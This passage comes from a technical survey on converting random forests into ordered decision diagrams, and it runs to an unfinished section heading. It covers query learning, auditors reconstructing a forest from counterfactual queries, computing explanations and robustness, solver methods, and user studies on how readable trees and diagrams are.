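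An ordered diagram for the original graph rule is easier to find. At each level, it only has to distinguish whether there has been no "yes", one "yes" and at which point, or two at the ends of an edge. All other cases have already reached class 0. With *v* points, the diagram has O(*v*²) nodes in any order, and a learner with both kinds of query can find the smallest one for a given order in polynomial time. Trees are harder because a good order has to be chosen separately on each branch.

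*Superconstant inapproximability of decision tree learning* (Koch, Strassle and Tan, 2024) proves that even finding a tree within any constant factor of the smallest size is still NP-hard, for a sufficiently small error rate. The proof takes the parity of several independent copies of a hard rule, which multiplies the gaps between the achievable and required sizes.

These results depend on the distribution of inputs and on the form of the learner's output. If all inputs are equally likely, a 2022 algorithm uses queries to find small trees in almost polynomial time. If the learner may return another kind of formula instead of a tree, it can learn decision trees from queries in polynomial time under any distribution.

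Without queries, a learner that receives only random labelled examples may be unable to learn decision trees efficiently, even if it can return any efficiently computable classifier. *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE* (Vardi, 2026) assumes that no fast algorithm can tell slightly noisy linear equations from random ones, a standard kind of assumption in cryptography. Under this assumption, no such learner can handle every tree with *m* variables and up to *m* leaves in polynomial time. The best known method takes *m*^(O(log *m*)) time, and a stronger version of the assumption implies that little improvement is possible.

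### An auditor who sees only the answers

An outside auditor may be able to send inputs to a forest and receive classes without seeing the trees. Nakamura's procedure would not work for this auditor as it stands, because it takes its threshold conditions from the trees. Its learner also queries assignments that no real input matches, so the auditor could not submit them. Choi and colleagues' highest-bit encoding would fix this by matching every assignment to a real input, but the auditor would still have to discover the thresholds.

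Some thresholds are easy to find by binary search. The three-tree forest assigns class 1 to x = 4, y = 7 and class 0 to x = 6, y = 7. The auditor can repeatedly test the midpoint between the two inputs where the class changes until the threshold at x = 5 is found. For 64-bit numbers, at most 64 halvings locate a threshold exactly. But this search never reveals the threshold at x = 3, because that threshold has no effect when y is 7. To find it, the auditor has to try values of y below 3. In a larger forest, a threshold may matter only for a rare combination of other features, and then the search has the same problem as in the single-combination forest.

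The auditor can still prove a proposed diagram wrong by finding one input where it disagrees with the ensemble, and can use random inputs to estimate how often they disagree. But those estimates depend on the distribution of inputs. In testable learning, a learner must use samples to check its assumptions about the distribution and, if they pass, do nearly as well as the best classifier of a given kind. *Limitations of Membership Queries in Testable Learning* (2025) shows that membership queries give little help with this. If a kind of classifier is hard to learn from random examples when the target matches it only approximately, testable learning for that kind remains hard even with queries. Researchers believe decision trees meet this condition.

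### Reconstruction from counterfactuals

Some services return counterfactuals as well as classes. For example, a lender might tell a rejected applicant that they would have been approved if their income were $20,000 higher.

The method in *From Counterfactuals to Trees* uses an oracle that takes an input and a region of the input space. The oracle returns a counterfactual, which is the nearest input in that region with a different class, or returns nothing if there is none. The method starts with the whole space and queries the oracle at the region's centre. If the oracle returns a counterfactual, the method splits the region at the counterfactual's values for the features that changed, then repeats the process on each part. If there is no counterfactual, the region has only one class and becomes a leaf. When no regions remain, the tree is exact.

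For the three-tree forest, let x range from 0 to 8 and y from 0 to 5. The centre, x = 4 and y = 2.5, is in class 0. The nearest input in class 1 has y = 3, so the method splits there. In the lower region, the centre is in class 0, and the class changes just below x = 3. In the upper region, the centre is in class 1, and the class changes at x = 5. The oracle then confirms that each of the four remaining regions has only one class. The method uses seven queries to find the smallest possible tree for this forest, without knowing any thresholds in advance.

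Exact reconstruction is possible because a counterfactual query can report that no counterfactual exists in a region. This confirms that every input in the region has the same class, so it answers an equivalence query for that region. A membership query gives the class of only one point. When a counterfactual does exist, the reply is also more informative than a class, because it leads directly to a boundary. In the single-combination forest, for example, a query about any input in class 0 returns the one assignment in class 1.

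The number of queries can still be large. If each counterfactual changes one feature, a tree with *L* leaves takes 2*L* − 1 queries, one for each split and one for each leaf. In the worst case, every cell created by the thresholds becomes a separate leaf, which would take 11 queries for the six cells of the three-tree forest and about 40,000 for the 20,000 cells of the merged iris forests. Any method needs at least 2*t* + 1 queries for a target with *t* thresholds, even with complete knowledge of the target. The paper proves that methods that divide the space in this way cannot improve the worst-case ratio of queries used to this lower bound by choosing points other than the centre.

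The measured counts are much lower. The tests on forests used only the COMPAS data, which have five features. The figures are averages over five runs.

| Trees | Forest nodes | Counterfactual queries |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 487 | 74 |
| 25 | 4,569 | 139 |
| 50 | 9,151 | 148 |
| 75 | 5,691 | 95 |
| 100 | 6,855 | 130 |

All the reconstructions were exact. Two earlier methods, which train a new model on counterfactuals, used 3,000 queries each and agreed with the forests on at least 98% of the inputs tested, but could not prove that their copies were exact. The query counts were probably low largely because the data had only five features, three of them yes/no, which limits how complicated the rules can be. They are weak evidence of how many queries a forest with 30 features would need, since such a forest can have an enormous number of cells.

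Answering each query is also computationally hard. In the experiments, an integer programming solver with access to the trees found the counterfactuals. For the forest that encodes the admissions checklist, deciding whether any input has a different class is the satisfiability problem, so no exact search for counterfactuals can be fast on every forest unless P = NP. If a service uses a faster, approximate search that misses a counterfactual, the reconstruction loses its guarantee.

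An auditor without such an oracle could try to imitate it with membership queries. With 100 yes/no features, checking every input that differs from a given one in up to three places takes 166,750 queries. *A query-optimal algorithm for finding counterfactuals* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gives a better method for monotone models, in which changing a "no" to a "yes" can never move an input from class 1 to class 0. If the nearest counterfactual differs in Δ features, the method takes about *S*^(O(Δ)) log *m* queries, where *S* is the largest number of features that can each, on their own, change the class of a single input. The paper also proves that exponential growth in Δ is unavoidable in the worst case. Forests need not be monotone, and proving that a region contains no counterfactual can require a query for every cell.

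The resulting tree can be very large even when the counterfactual oracle is perfect. Any single tree that computes the majority function of 101 conditions is astronomically large, and the method needs a separate query to confirm each leaf. The ordered decision diagram for the same function has 2,603 nodes, and by Nakamura's bounds, finding it takes at most 2,603 equivalence queries and some tens of millions of membership queries.

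## What a computer can check on the diagram

A computer can answer many questions about an ordered diagram by visiting each node once, even if the diagram has too many paths to list. The result at each node depends only on the results at the two nodes below it, so a program can start at the sinks and work up, storing one result per node.

### One pass over the nodes

To find the share of assignments in class 1, the program gives the sink for class 1 the value 1 and every other sink the value 0. If *v* is an inner node and its two answers lead to *v*₀ ("no") and *v*₁ ("yes"), its share is

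$$p(v) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,p(v_0) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,p(v_1).$$

With *m* variables, the number of assignments in class 1 is the share at the root times 2^*m*. Variables that a path skips don't affect the share, so they need no special treatment.

A similar recursion measures how far an input is from another class. Let *r*(*v*) be the smallest number of answers that have to change, from node *v* down, for the input's path to end in a different class. This number is infinite at the sink for the input's own class and 0 at every other sink. At an inner node, the input's own answer costs nothing and the other answer costs one change:

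$$r(v) = \min\{\,r(v_{\text{own}}),\ 1 + r(v_{\text{other}})\,\}.$$

The table shows the results of both recursions on the six-node diagram for the three-tree forest. The last column is for the input x = 2, y = 7, which meets a and c, fails b and gets class 1.

| Node | Share of assignments in class 1 | Answers to change for x = 2, y = 7 |
|---|---|---|
| c | 1/2 | 1 |
| b after a "no" at the root | 1/4 | 1 |
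| b after a "yes" at the root | 3/4 | 2 |
| a (root) | 1/2 | 2 |

Four of the eight assignments are in class 1, as in the truth table. Two of this input's answers must change for it to reach class 0.

A program can also test whether a given subset of an input's answers determines its class. Starting at the root, it follows the given answer at each condition that has one and takes both branches everywhere else. If it reaches only one class, the given answers are enough. In the example, answering no to b and yes to c leads to class 1 whatever the answer to a. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* uses this test to find a sufficient reason in polynomial time. The program starts with all of the input's values and goes through them one by one, dropping a value only if the rest still determine the class. None of the values left at the end can be dropped, but a different sufficient set might be smaller.

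The same search can verify a general rule. Murtovi and colleagues built this into their tool Forest GUMP and tested the rule that a small iris forest classifies every flower with petals shorter than 5.3 cm and narrower than 1.67 cm as *setosa* or *versicolor*. The program restricts the diagram to such flowers and checks which sinks remain. The sink for the third species is gone, so the rule holds for this forest. If it had remained, a path to it would have described a counterexample.

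A computer can also check whether any node in the diagram tests a protected feature, such as an applicant's age. If none does, changing the age alone can never change the class. Other features may still reveal something about the applicant's age, and the diagram cannot rule that out.

A program can check whether two models always agree by matching their reduced diagrams node for node, if both use the same variable order. To find where the models differ, it walks down both diagrams together and builds a combined diagram in which each path ends in a sink labelled "agree" or "disagree". Combining two 1,000-node diagrams produces at most about a million nodes, and the counting recursion then gives the share of assignments on which the models disagree. The three-tree forest and the rule "class 1 if c holds" disagree on two of the eight assignments. Murtovi and colleagues use this method to show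 which flowers a forest classifies differently after they add a third tree.

### Real inputs and whole features

The recursions treat the conditions as independent, so impossible assignments can distort the answers. The three-tree forest always gives class 1 if x is below 3. But a program that fixes only a (x is below 3) on the plain six-node diagram can still reach class 0 by taking "yes" at b and "no" at c, which is impossible when x is below 3. The program therefore adds a second condition. For x = 2, y = 7, it might return "x is below 3 and y is at least 3", which wrongly suggests that y matters, or "x is below 3 and x is below 5", which is correct but redundant.

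Errors of this kind can only be false counterexamples. Every real input corresponds to some assignment, so if certain conditions fix the class for every assignment in the plain diagram, they also fix it for every real input. If the program finds a counterexample, it has to check that a real input can produce it. Similarly, a feature that no node tests is irrelevant, but a feature that some node tests may matter only on impossible assignments.

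Removing the impossible paths first solves part of the problem. In the five-node diagram for the three-tree forest, a "yes" at the root leads straight to class 1, which confirms that "x is below 3" is enough to guarantee that class. But the search can still give a wrong result if it ignores what the fixed answers imply. For example, fixing "b yes, c no" means that y is below 3 and x is at least 5. Every such input gets class 0, but the search takes both branches at the root and reaches class 1 through "x is below 3", which is impossible when x is at least 5.

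To be right whichever answer it gives, the program has to start with a record of the fixed conditions and skip every branch that contradicts it, as Forest GUMP does when it tests a rule. It may then have to visit the same node several times with different records.

Removing impossible paths from the whole diagram can also leave redundant conditions in an explanation. Murtovi and colleagues explain why a forest of 20 trees classifies one flower as *setosa*. In a diagram that separates *setosa* from the other species, the flower's path has five conditions: the petals are at least 0.75 cm wide and shorter than 4.95, 4.85, 2.6 and 2.45 cm. The 2.45 cm limit implies the other three limits on length, so two conditions remain. Deleting implied conditions doesn't guarantee a minimal explanation, although Murtovi and colleagues call this one minimal. The *setosa* flowers in the iris data all have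 petals narrower than 0.75 cm, so the condition on width may be unnecessary too. The search described above could determine whether it is.

Removing impossible paths may leave two diagrams of the same rule that no longer match node for node. Murtovi and colleagues show that a program can still prove them equal by walking down both to build a combined diagram, then removing its impossible paths. If the two diagrams are equal, only the sink "agree" remains.

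Counting is harder to correct. Suppose x and y are independent, with x uniform between 0 and 8 and y uniform between 0 and 5. The three-tree forest assigns class 1 to 47.5% of inputs. Replacing the halves in the recursion with the true probabilities of a, b and c (3/8, 3/5 and 5/8) gives 44.7% instead, because the recursion treats a and c as independent even though both depend on x.

A program could combine the diagram with a second one that excludes impossible assignments, but the second diagram may be huge. Suppose 30 features have two thresholds each and the order puts all the lower thresholds before all the higher ones. The second diagram then needs a separate node for each combination of answers to the 30 lower thresholds, which takes more than two billion nodes in total. Using one variable per feature, with a branch for each interval, avoids this. For the three-tree forest, the share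 is then 3/8 for x below 3, plus 2/8 × 2/5 for x from 3 to below 5 with y at least 3, which is 47.5%.

Robustness is the number of features that must change to reach another class, but the recursion above counts changed conditions. For the input x = 2, y = 7, the answers to two conditions must change, but moving x from 2 to 6 changes both, so the robustness is 1. In the merged waveform forests, which have almost 150 thresholds per feature, changing one feature could change well over 100 answers. The recursion can also give too low a number if no input can produce the nearest assignment in another class. If the diagram has one variable per feature, the same recursion counts features correctly, because following the branch that contains the input's value adds 0 to the count and following any other branch adds 1.

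### Trees, diagrams and forests compared

*What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) measures interpretability by how hard it is for a computer to explain a model's decisions, and compares single trees with ensembles on five questions. The table adds ordered diagrams, for which "polynomial" means polynomial in the size of the diagram.

| Question about one input | Single tree | Ordered diagram | Tree ensemble |
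|---|---|---|---|
| Do these feature values fix the class? | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| How few features must change to change the class? | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| With these values fixed, what share of inputs keeps the class? | polynomial | polynomial | #P-complete |
| What is a feature's Shapley value? | polynomial | polynomial | #P-hard |
| What is the smallest set of values that fixes the class? | NP-complete | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

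#P is the class of problems that ask how many solutions a problem has, where NP asks only whether there is one. Σ₂ᵖ contains problems that would still be in NP if a solver answered every satisfiability question for free, and researchers believe that some of them are harder than anything in NP. A Shapley value divides the credit for a prediction among the features by averaging the effect of each feature over all the sets of other features that might be known.

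The results for trees carry over to ordered diagrams on all five questions. A diagram can have exponentially more paths than nodes, but the algorithms visit each node rather than follow every path. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* proves that the results carry over for the search and the smallest change, and the counting recursion covers the third question. If the features are independent, Shapley values can be computed by counting, using a result by Van den Broeck and colleagues that Bassan and colleagues also use.

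Finding a smallest sufficient reason is hard even for a single tree. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* shows this with the hitting set problem, which is to find the fewest elements that include at least one member of every set in a given list. The proof uses a tree with one yes/no feature per element. The tree gives class 1 only to inputs whose "yes" features are exactly the members of one listed set.

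The input whose answers are all "no" gets class 0. Fixing some of its answers guarantees class 0 only if they include a member of every listed set. If they miss a set, the remaining answers could still change to match it. The smallest sufficient reason is therefore the smallest hitting set. All paths in the tree test the features in the same order, so merging its leaves gives an ordered diagram, and finding the smallest sufficient reason is just as hard on that diagram.

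For a forest, the hard part of answering the other four questions is the conversion. Once the 399-tree forest for the admissions checklist has been converted to a reduced diagram, a program can immediately check whether the diagram is a single sink, which would mean that the forest gives the same output for every input. A conversion that was fast on every forest would therefore solve satisfiability quickly.

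Bassan and colleagues also show that all five questions stay hard for ensembles of many trees, even if each tree is tiny. With a fixed number of trees, the first four can be answered in polynomial time, because a program can try every combination of one leaf per tree. A forest with 300 leaves has a million combinations if it has three trees of 100 leaves each, but about 5 × 10^47 if it has 100 trees of three leaves each.

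Bassan and colleagues therefore recommend a few deep trees over many shallow ones when explanations matter. Using fewer trees may reduce accuracy, since a forest gets much of its accuracy from having many. The advice applies only to trees, because ensembles of just two linear models, which compare a weighted sum of the features with a threshold, are already hard to explain.

### Reasons and robustness in compiled forests

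Ji and Darwiche answered such questions for real forests after converting them into decision graphs. A program can derive the complete reason for a decision from such a graph. The complete reason is a formula built from the input's feature values, and a set of these values satisfies it exactly when those values alone determine the class.

Ji and Darwiche illustrate this with a small tree that predicts whether patients are susceptible to a disease. Susan is over 55, has blood type A and is overweight, and the tree predicts that she is susceptible. The complete reason is

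$$\text{over 55} \land (\text{type A} \lor \text{overweight}).$$

Susan's age and blood type are one sufficient reason, and her age and weight are another.

The computer calculates robustness recursively from this formula. A single feature value counts as 1. An AND takes the smaller of its two sides' numbers, because making either side false is enough to make the AND false. An OR takes their sum, because both sides must become false and they never share a feature. For Susan, the result is min(1, 1 + 1) = 1, because changing her age alone can change the prediction.

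If Susan's age stays the same, both her blood type and her weight have to change to reverse the prediction, and only some combinations work. For example, changing them to type O and normal weight reverses it, but changing them to type AB and underweight does not. Ji and Darwiche therefore use a more detailed formula to find all the shortest changes that reverse the prediction.

They explained up to 100 test inputs for each of 19 data sets, using forests with trees of depth at most four. The table shows averages per decision.

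| Data set | Features | Trees | Sufficient reasons | Time to list them | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 4 | 100 | 1.00 | 0.0001 seconds | 1.00 |
| Appendicitis | 7 | 100 | 6.44 | 0.01 seconds | 1.88 |
| mofn-3-7-10 | 10 | 100 | 3.98 | 0.0001 seconds | 1.90 |
| Wine recognition | 13 | 25 | 40.3 | 1.3 seconds | 1.41 |
| Ring | 20 | 25 | 132 | 7.4 seconds | 1.21 |
| Ionosphere | 34 | 16 | 761 | 77 seconds | 1.73 |

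For the iris forest, every decision tested has exactly one sufficient reason. The ionosphere forest has only 16 small trees, but its decisions have 761 sufficient reasons on average. Each is a correct explanation, so a program that returns only one leaves out hundreds of others. The number of reasons is a property of the decision, so a faster program would not reduce it.

How long it takes to convert a forest is a poor guide to how long it takes to explain its decisions. Converting the appendicitis forest took 34 minutes per class, more than four times as long as converting the ionosphere forest, but listing all the reasons for one of its decisions took a hundredth of a second.

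Average robustness ranged from 1.00 to 1.90 features across the 19 data sets. Robustness counts how many features must change to change the class, but ignores how far they move, so these low values don't mean that a small measurement error would often change the class. In the three-tree forest, x = 2, y = 7 has robustness 1, but x has to rise from 2 to at least 5 to change the class. It is not surprising that changing one feature is often enough in a forest with four numerical features, since that feature can move anywhere in its range.

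### Solvers that work on the forest

A solver can do many of the same checks without a diagram. *Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations* (Audemard, Bellart and colleagues, 2021) uses a SAT solver to test whether a set of feature values fixes the class. The solver searches for an input that has those values but gets a different class. If it proves that there is none, the values fix the class.

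Izza and Marques-Silva (2021) turned this kind of test into a method for finding sufficient reasons. Requiring a different class contradicts the input's values, and their program looks for a minimal set of those values that keeps the contradiction. A set is a sufficient reason if it fixes the class and no smaller part of it does, and both conditions are hard to check. Audemard and colleagues nevertheless describe the method as quite efficient in practice.

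Audemard and colleagues also propose a kind of explanation called the majoritary reason, which needs neither a solver nor a diagram. It is a minimal set of feature values that fixes the votes of more than half the trees. A program can find such a set quickly because it can check each tree separately, but the set may contain unnecessary features.

In their example, three trees recognise *Cattleya* orchids from four features: fragrance, one or two leaves, large flowers and sympodial growth. For an orchid with all four, fragrance and sympodial growth together are a sufficient reason. Every majoritary reason needs three features, because fragrance and sympodial growth guarantee that most of the trees vote yes, but which trees do so depends on the other features.

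Murtovi and colleagues list further methods for verifying forests directly. One uses a graph with a node for each leaf and an edge between two leaves of different trees if some input can reach both. It searches this graph for cliques, which are sets of nodes that are all connected to each other. Each leaf covers a box-shaped region, and if every two boxes in a set overlap, all of them share a point. A clique with one leaf from every tree is therefore a combination of votes that a real input can produce.

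Recent solvers can find the smallest change to an input that alters the prediction of a forest of practical size. *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (Khouna, Emine and colleagues, 2026) uses constraint programming, in which a solver repeatedly rules out values that cannot be part of a solution. Each numerical feature has one variable for the interval that contains its value, which prevents impossible assignments. The solver chooses an interval for each feature and the matching leaf in each tree, requires the forest to predict the new class, and minimises the distance from the original input.

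The main tests used ensembles of 100 trees with depth at most five on ten data sets, with 250 searches per data set. For forests that average class probabilities, the median time to find the smallest change and prove it optimal, including building the model for the solver, ranged from 1.4 seconds for student grades to 11.6 seconds for spam, which has 57 numerical features. An earlier method based on integer programming took between 5.8 and 62 seconds. For majority-vote forests, the most effective method was one published by Raevskaya and Lehtonen in 2025. It uses a MaxSAT solver, which satisfies all the compulsory clauses and maximizes the total weight of the optional clauses it satisfies. Other tests used up to 500 trees, with a limit of 15 minutes per search.

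These times are for minimising the total distance moved, which often matters more to a person than the number of features changed. The solver can also count changed features, which gives a measure of robustness. A proof of optimality is useful because quick approximate methods sometimes return changes more than ten times as large as necessary.

The smallest change can lead to an input that would hardly ever occur. Khouna and colleagues checked their results with an outlier detector, and only 18% were plausible on the seeds data and 22% on the breast cancer data. When they required plausibility, every result passed, and the median times rose to between 9.3 and 43 seconds. Robustness computed on a diagram has the same weakness, since the diagram covers every combination of feature values. A program could combine the diagram with one for the outlier detector, but the combined diagram might be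 very large.

### One conversion or many solver calls

Whether a conversion saves time depends partly on how many questions follow it. For wine recognition, Ji and Darwiche's conversion took about 53 minutes for each of three classes, or 2.6 hours in total. A solver that needs five seconds per question could answer about 1,900 questions in that time. The iris conversion took about 12 seconds, so it would save time by the third question. These comparisons are rough because the solver times come from other forests, computers and kinds of question.

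A solver is well suited to finding one counterexample, one reason or one smallest change, but less suited to listing every reason or counting inputs. It would have to find all 761 reasons for an ionosphere decision one at a time, whereas Ji and Darwiche's program took about a tenth of a second per reason once the conversion was complete. An ordinary solver also stops when it finds a solution, while an ordered diagram with one variable per feature allows inputs to be counted in a single pass.

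A lender that uses one forest for a year and has to explain thousands of decisions could justify a long conversion. If it retrains the forest every week, it has to repeat the conversion each time. A failed conversion is also worse than a solver timeout. If the diagram outgrows the computer's memory, the lender can't use it to answer any questions, whereas a solver that runs out of time on one input may still succeed on the next.

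Query learning makes the comparison less favourable to the diagram. With a solver as the oracle, learning the full diagram of a breast cancer forest could take hundreds of solver calls before anyone can use it to answer a question about a decision. With the training data as the oracle, learning takes less computation, but the checks are exact only for the learned diagram. A rule that holds for every input to one of Nakamura's waveform diagrams may fail for the original forest, because the two disagree on at least 15% of the test examples.

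## Whether people can read the diagrams

A program can work through a million-node diagram one node at a time, but a person has to keep the relevant part in mind, and the size of that part depends on what they want to know. In the 2016 essay *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, the computer scientist Zachary Lipton distinguishes understanding a whole model from understanding its parts. A person can simulate a model if they can work through every step from input to prediction in a reasonable time. A model is decomposable if each part, such as a single test, makes sense on its own.

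Lipton also points out that a decision tree can be very large even when every path through it is short, so simulating it could mean either following one path or understanding the whole tree. With a decision diagram, following one path can be far less work than understanding the whole diagram.

### One path and the whole graph

To classify an input by hand, a reader follows a single path, never checks the same condition twice, and has no votes to count. The table shows how much work this saves in the diagrams that Gossen and Steffen compiled from forests of 10,000 trees, with steps averaged over each data set.

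| Data set | Diagram nodes | Steps per input in forest | Steps per input in diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenses | 11 | 43,884 | 3.7 |
| Balance scale | 144 | 80,277 | 8.2 |
| Vote | 1,148 | 69,217 | 8.3 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 1,529 | 107,301 | 14.2 |
| Breast cancer | 3,760 | 130,361 | 17.7 |

Nobody could follow 130,000 steps through the forest, but a patient reader could follow 18 steps through the breast cancer diagram. Following that path would still leave more than 3,700 of the diagram's nodes unread.

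Even a single path can be awkward to interpret, because it may test the same feature more than once with different thresholds. In an example from Gossen and Steffen, the path for one iris has six conditions. One follows from another, and the other five require a petal length between 2.6 and 2.7 cm, a petal width between 1.45 and 1.65 cm, and a sepal length below 7.05 cm. These conditions are a correct reason for the class, but they cover only flowers within that one-millimetre range of petal length.

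A path can also include tests that the decision doesn't need, as one does in the plain diagram for the three-tree forest when x and y are both below 3. Ordinary trees have this problem too, but a diagram's fixed order can add to it, because the diagram as a whole may need a test that is redundant on a particular path.

Reading all 242 nodes of the average breast cancer diagram that Nakamura's learner produced would take about 20 minutes at five seconds per node. The waveform diagram would take more than 100 days without a break, and the reader would still have to work out how the nodes fit together.

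### What merged branches show and hide

Gossen and Steffen claim that their diagrams are as easy to understand as trees because the two forms are similar, but they did not test this on readers. They suggest that anyone who dislikes the merged branches can expand the diagram into a tree. For the three-tree forest, this turns six nodes into eleven. For the majority function on 101 conditions, the tree would be astronomically large, so the suggestion works only for diagrams that are already fairly simple.

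Their other suggestion, a separate diagram for each class, is more useful. For their small iris forest, the three separate diagrams have fewer nodes in total than the single diagram covering all three species. Someone who only wants to know when the forest predicts *setosa* can ignore the tests that distinguish the other two species from each other.

*Explaining Control Policies through Predicate Decision Diagrams* makes a more general case for merging. It compares merged branches to shared code in software, which a programmer has to understand only once. It also appeals to Occam's razor, arguing that the smallest explanation is the best. Its evidence is about size. A single test such as "temperature is at most 19" replaces at least five tests on the binary digits of the temperature, and diagrams that use such tests are on average 77% smaller than those that test digits. Decision trees were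 already 73% smaller, so merging adds little to the reduction.

The same paper leaves out complemented edges, a standard way of making diagrams smaller still, because they make diagrams much harder to understand. A complemented edge carries a mark that reverses the output, so a function and its opposite can share nodes. Leaving these edges out is sensible, but the reason for doing so implies that the smallest diagram isn't always the easiest to read.

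The comparison with software also has a weakness, because shared code usually has a name that describes what it does, whereas a shared node has only its test. In the diagram for the majority of 101 conditions, about 126 trillion routes lead to one of the nodes halfway down. That node is still easy to understand, because exactly 25 of the first 50 conditions hold on every route to it. A reader who has this label doesn't need to know the route. Neither the learner nor the compilers supply such labels, and many nodes in a forest's diagram may have no short description.

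Merging nodes is a drawback for a reader who wants to know why the forest refused a particular applicant. Several paths can lead to a shared node, so the reader has to keep a separate record of the answers that led there.

### What user studies have measured

No published study appears to have asked people to read exact diagrams made from forests. In the closest comparison, *Comprehensible Credit-Scoring Knowledge Visualization Using Decision Tables and Diagrams*, Mues, Huysmans and colleagues present credit-scoring rules as decision tables and as decision diagrams. They judge the two by compactness, so it remains open whether loan officers would understand them. The evidence about readers comes from other kinds of model.

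Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) conducted the most detailed study of trees, *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*. They recruited 69 researchers, university staff and students, 52 of whom completed all 98 questions. The trees sorted animals into familiar groups such as birds and fish, and had 3 to 11 leaves and at most 20 nodes. The first four tasks measured participants' speed and accuracy.

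| Task | Correct answers | Mean time per question |
|---|---|---|
| Classify an animal | 97.6% | 17.8 seconds |
| Say which features must change to reach another class | 87.7% | 27.3 seconds |
| Check whether the tree agrees with a statement | 96.0% | 15.9 seconds |
| Find the unusual property of some animals in a class | 72.8% | 25.9 seconds |

Following a path was easy, but finding an exception was much harder, even in trees this small. Training helped, as data-mining experts answered 89% of the questions on the last task correctly, compared with 64% for students. An auditor who works with such models every day might therefore do better than an applicant seeing one for the first time.

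The depth of the leaf that a question required had the strongest influence. In the classification task, a deeper leaf made people significantly slower in 13 of 18 comparisons, but it didn't make them less accurate. The deepest leaf in the study was seven tests down. An average path in the compiled breast cancer diagram is more than twice as long, and nobody has measured whether people stay accurate on paths of that length.

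When people rated whole trees in a study by Piltaver and colleagues, their ratings had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of leaves, across 11 trees. Counting leaves doesn't work for a diagram, which has one sink per class however complicated its rule is. Counting nodes instead would give a node with one parent the same weight as a node with 50. Piltaver and colleagues also warn against applying their results to much larger trees. Nakamura's iris diagrams average 19.4 nodes, which makes them about as large as the largest trees in the study, and the other diagrams learned from forests are far larger.

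A graph may not be the best way to display a small diagram. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) compared decision tables with binary trees and two kinds of rules. Business students new to all these formats classified inputs, checked statements and judged whether two models were equivalent. They were more accurate, faster and more confident with tables, and preferred them. In the tables that did best, each input matches exactly one entry. A program can produce such a table from a diagram by writing out each path as a row, which gives four rows for the five-node version of the three-tree diagram. The number of paths can grow exponentially with the number of nodes, so this too works only for small diagrams.

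Isaac Lage and colleagues tested people on sets of logical rules in the 2019 paper *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*. Longer rule sets slowed people down, but new intermediate concepts, which the reader had to work out and then use elsewhere, slowed them more. Repeating terms had little effect. This is indirect evidence against the comparison with shared code, because a shared part of a diagram resembles an intermediate concept, while expanding it into a tree only adds repetition. The result may not carry over to diagrams, since the study used rule sets.

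Being able to predict a model's output may not help people spot its errors. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues report a series of experiments with 3,800 participants. People estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a linear model that used two or eight features and either showed or hid its workings. Those who could see the workings of a two-feature model were best at predicting its output. But people who could see a model's workings were worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. An auditor could likewise follow a path through a diagram correctly and still miss that its result makes no sense.

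A program can also try to predict readability. In the experiments in *Optimizing Decision Trees for Enhanced Human Comprehension*, people learned from decision trees to recognise cases that called for further cancer tests. How well they understood a tree was related to its characteristics, and the researchers trained a model to predict comprehension from those characteristics. In later experiments on Crohn's disease, when the model selected the trees, people understood them better and classified cases more accurately. A similar model could help choose among diagrams that represent the same rule, but someone would first have to collect data on how people read diagrams.

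### One rule, many trees

People who can follow a tree may still draw the wrong conclusion from its shape. McTavish, Boner and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees*, study trees that differ in structure but never in the class they assign to an input. Their simplest example is a rule that gives class 1 only when conditions p and q both hold. One tree for this rule tests p first, and another tests q first. A reader could mistake the condition at the root of either tree for the more important one, although p and q are interchangeable in the rule.

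A common measure of importance has a similar flaw. It scores each test by how much the test reduces Gini impurity, the chance that two inputs drawn at random from a group belong to different classes. Suppose all four combinations of answers are equally common. At the root, the impurity is 2 × 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/8. Testing p puts half the inputs in a group that is all class 0 and the other half in a group split evenly between the classes, for an average impurity of 1/4. The test of p therefore scores 1/8, and the test of q, which removes the remaining impurity, scores 1/4. In the other tree, p scores twice as high as q.

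The shape also matters when information is missing. A reader who knows that q fails but doesn't know whether p holds can reach class 0 in the tree that tests q first, but can't get past the root of the tree that tests p first.

Such duplicates are common. For each of four data sets, McTavish and colleagues collected all the small trees whose score, a combination of error rate and size, was close to the best possible. They then counted the different rules these trees represented.

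| Data set | Trees | Without trivial redundancies | Different rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 12,785 | 3,913 | 2,135 |
| Coupons | 666 | 136 | 55 |
| Wine quality | 6,936 | 2,341 | 1,409 |
| Breast cancer | 24,052 | 11,990 | 4,657 |

On the coupon data, there are about 12 trees for every rule. An analyst who receives one of them has no reason to think its order of tests is better than the others.

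A reduced ordered diagram removes part of this problem. If a program converts both trees for the rule "p and q" with p first, it gets the same diagram twice, which shows that the trees are equivalent. But the order is still a choice, and putting q first gives a different diagram.

The three-tree forest shows that the choice of order may have little to do with the rule. If a, b and c are treated as independent, there are six possible orders. Each gives a six-node diagram in which one node tests the first condition, two test the second and one tests the third. Any of the conditions can therefore come first, come last or appear twice, even though each decides exactly one vote in the forest.

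When the conditions are independent, every order of the conditions gives the same list of relevant ones, because a reduced diagram leaves out the irrelevant ones. For ranking conditions, a measure that uses only the model's outputs, such as Breiman's shuffling method, is a better guide than position in the diagram. It gives the same result for equivalent trees and diagrams, although it can still mislead when features carry overlapping information.

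McTavish and colleagues avoid choosing an order by converting each tree into logical formulas. One version lists every minimal set of answers that guarantees a class. For class 1 in the three-tree forest, the list is "a and not b", "a and c", and "c and not b". This shows at once that any two of the three votes are enough.

The list is easy to read when it is short, but it can be far longer than a diagram. A majority vote over 101 conditions has about 2 × 10^29 minimal sets for class 1, one for each way to choose 51 of the conditions. McTavish and colleagues work with small trees, for which the simplification is fast even though the general problem is NP-complete. For a large forest, removing the effect of the order can leave a list that is even harder to read than the diagram.

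### Shorter models that are only approximate

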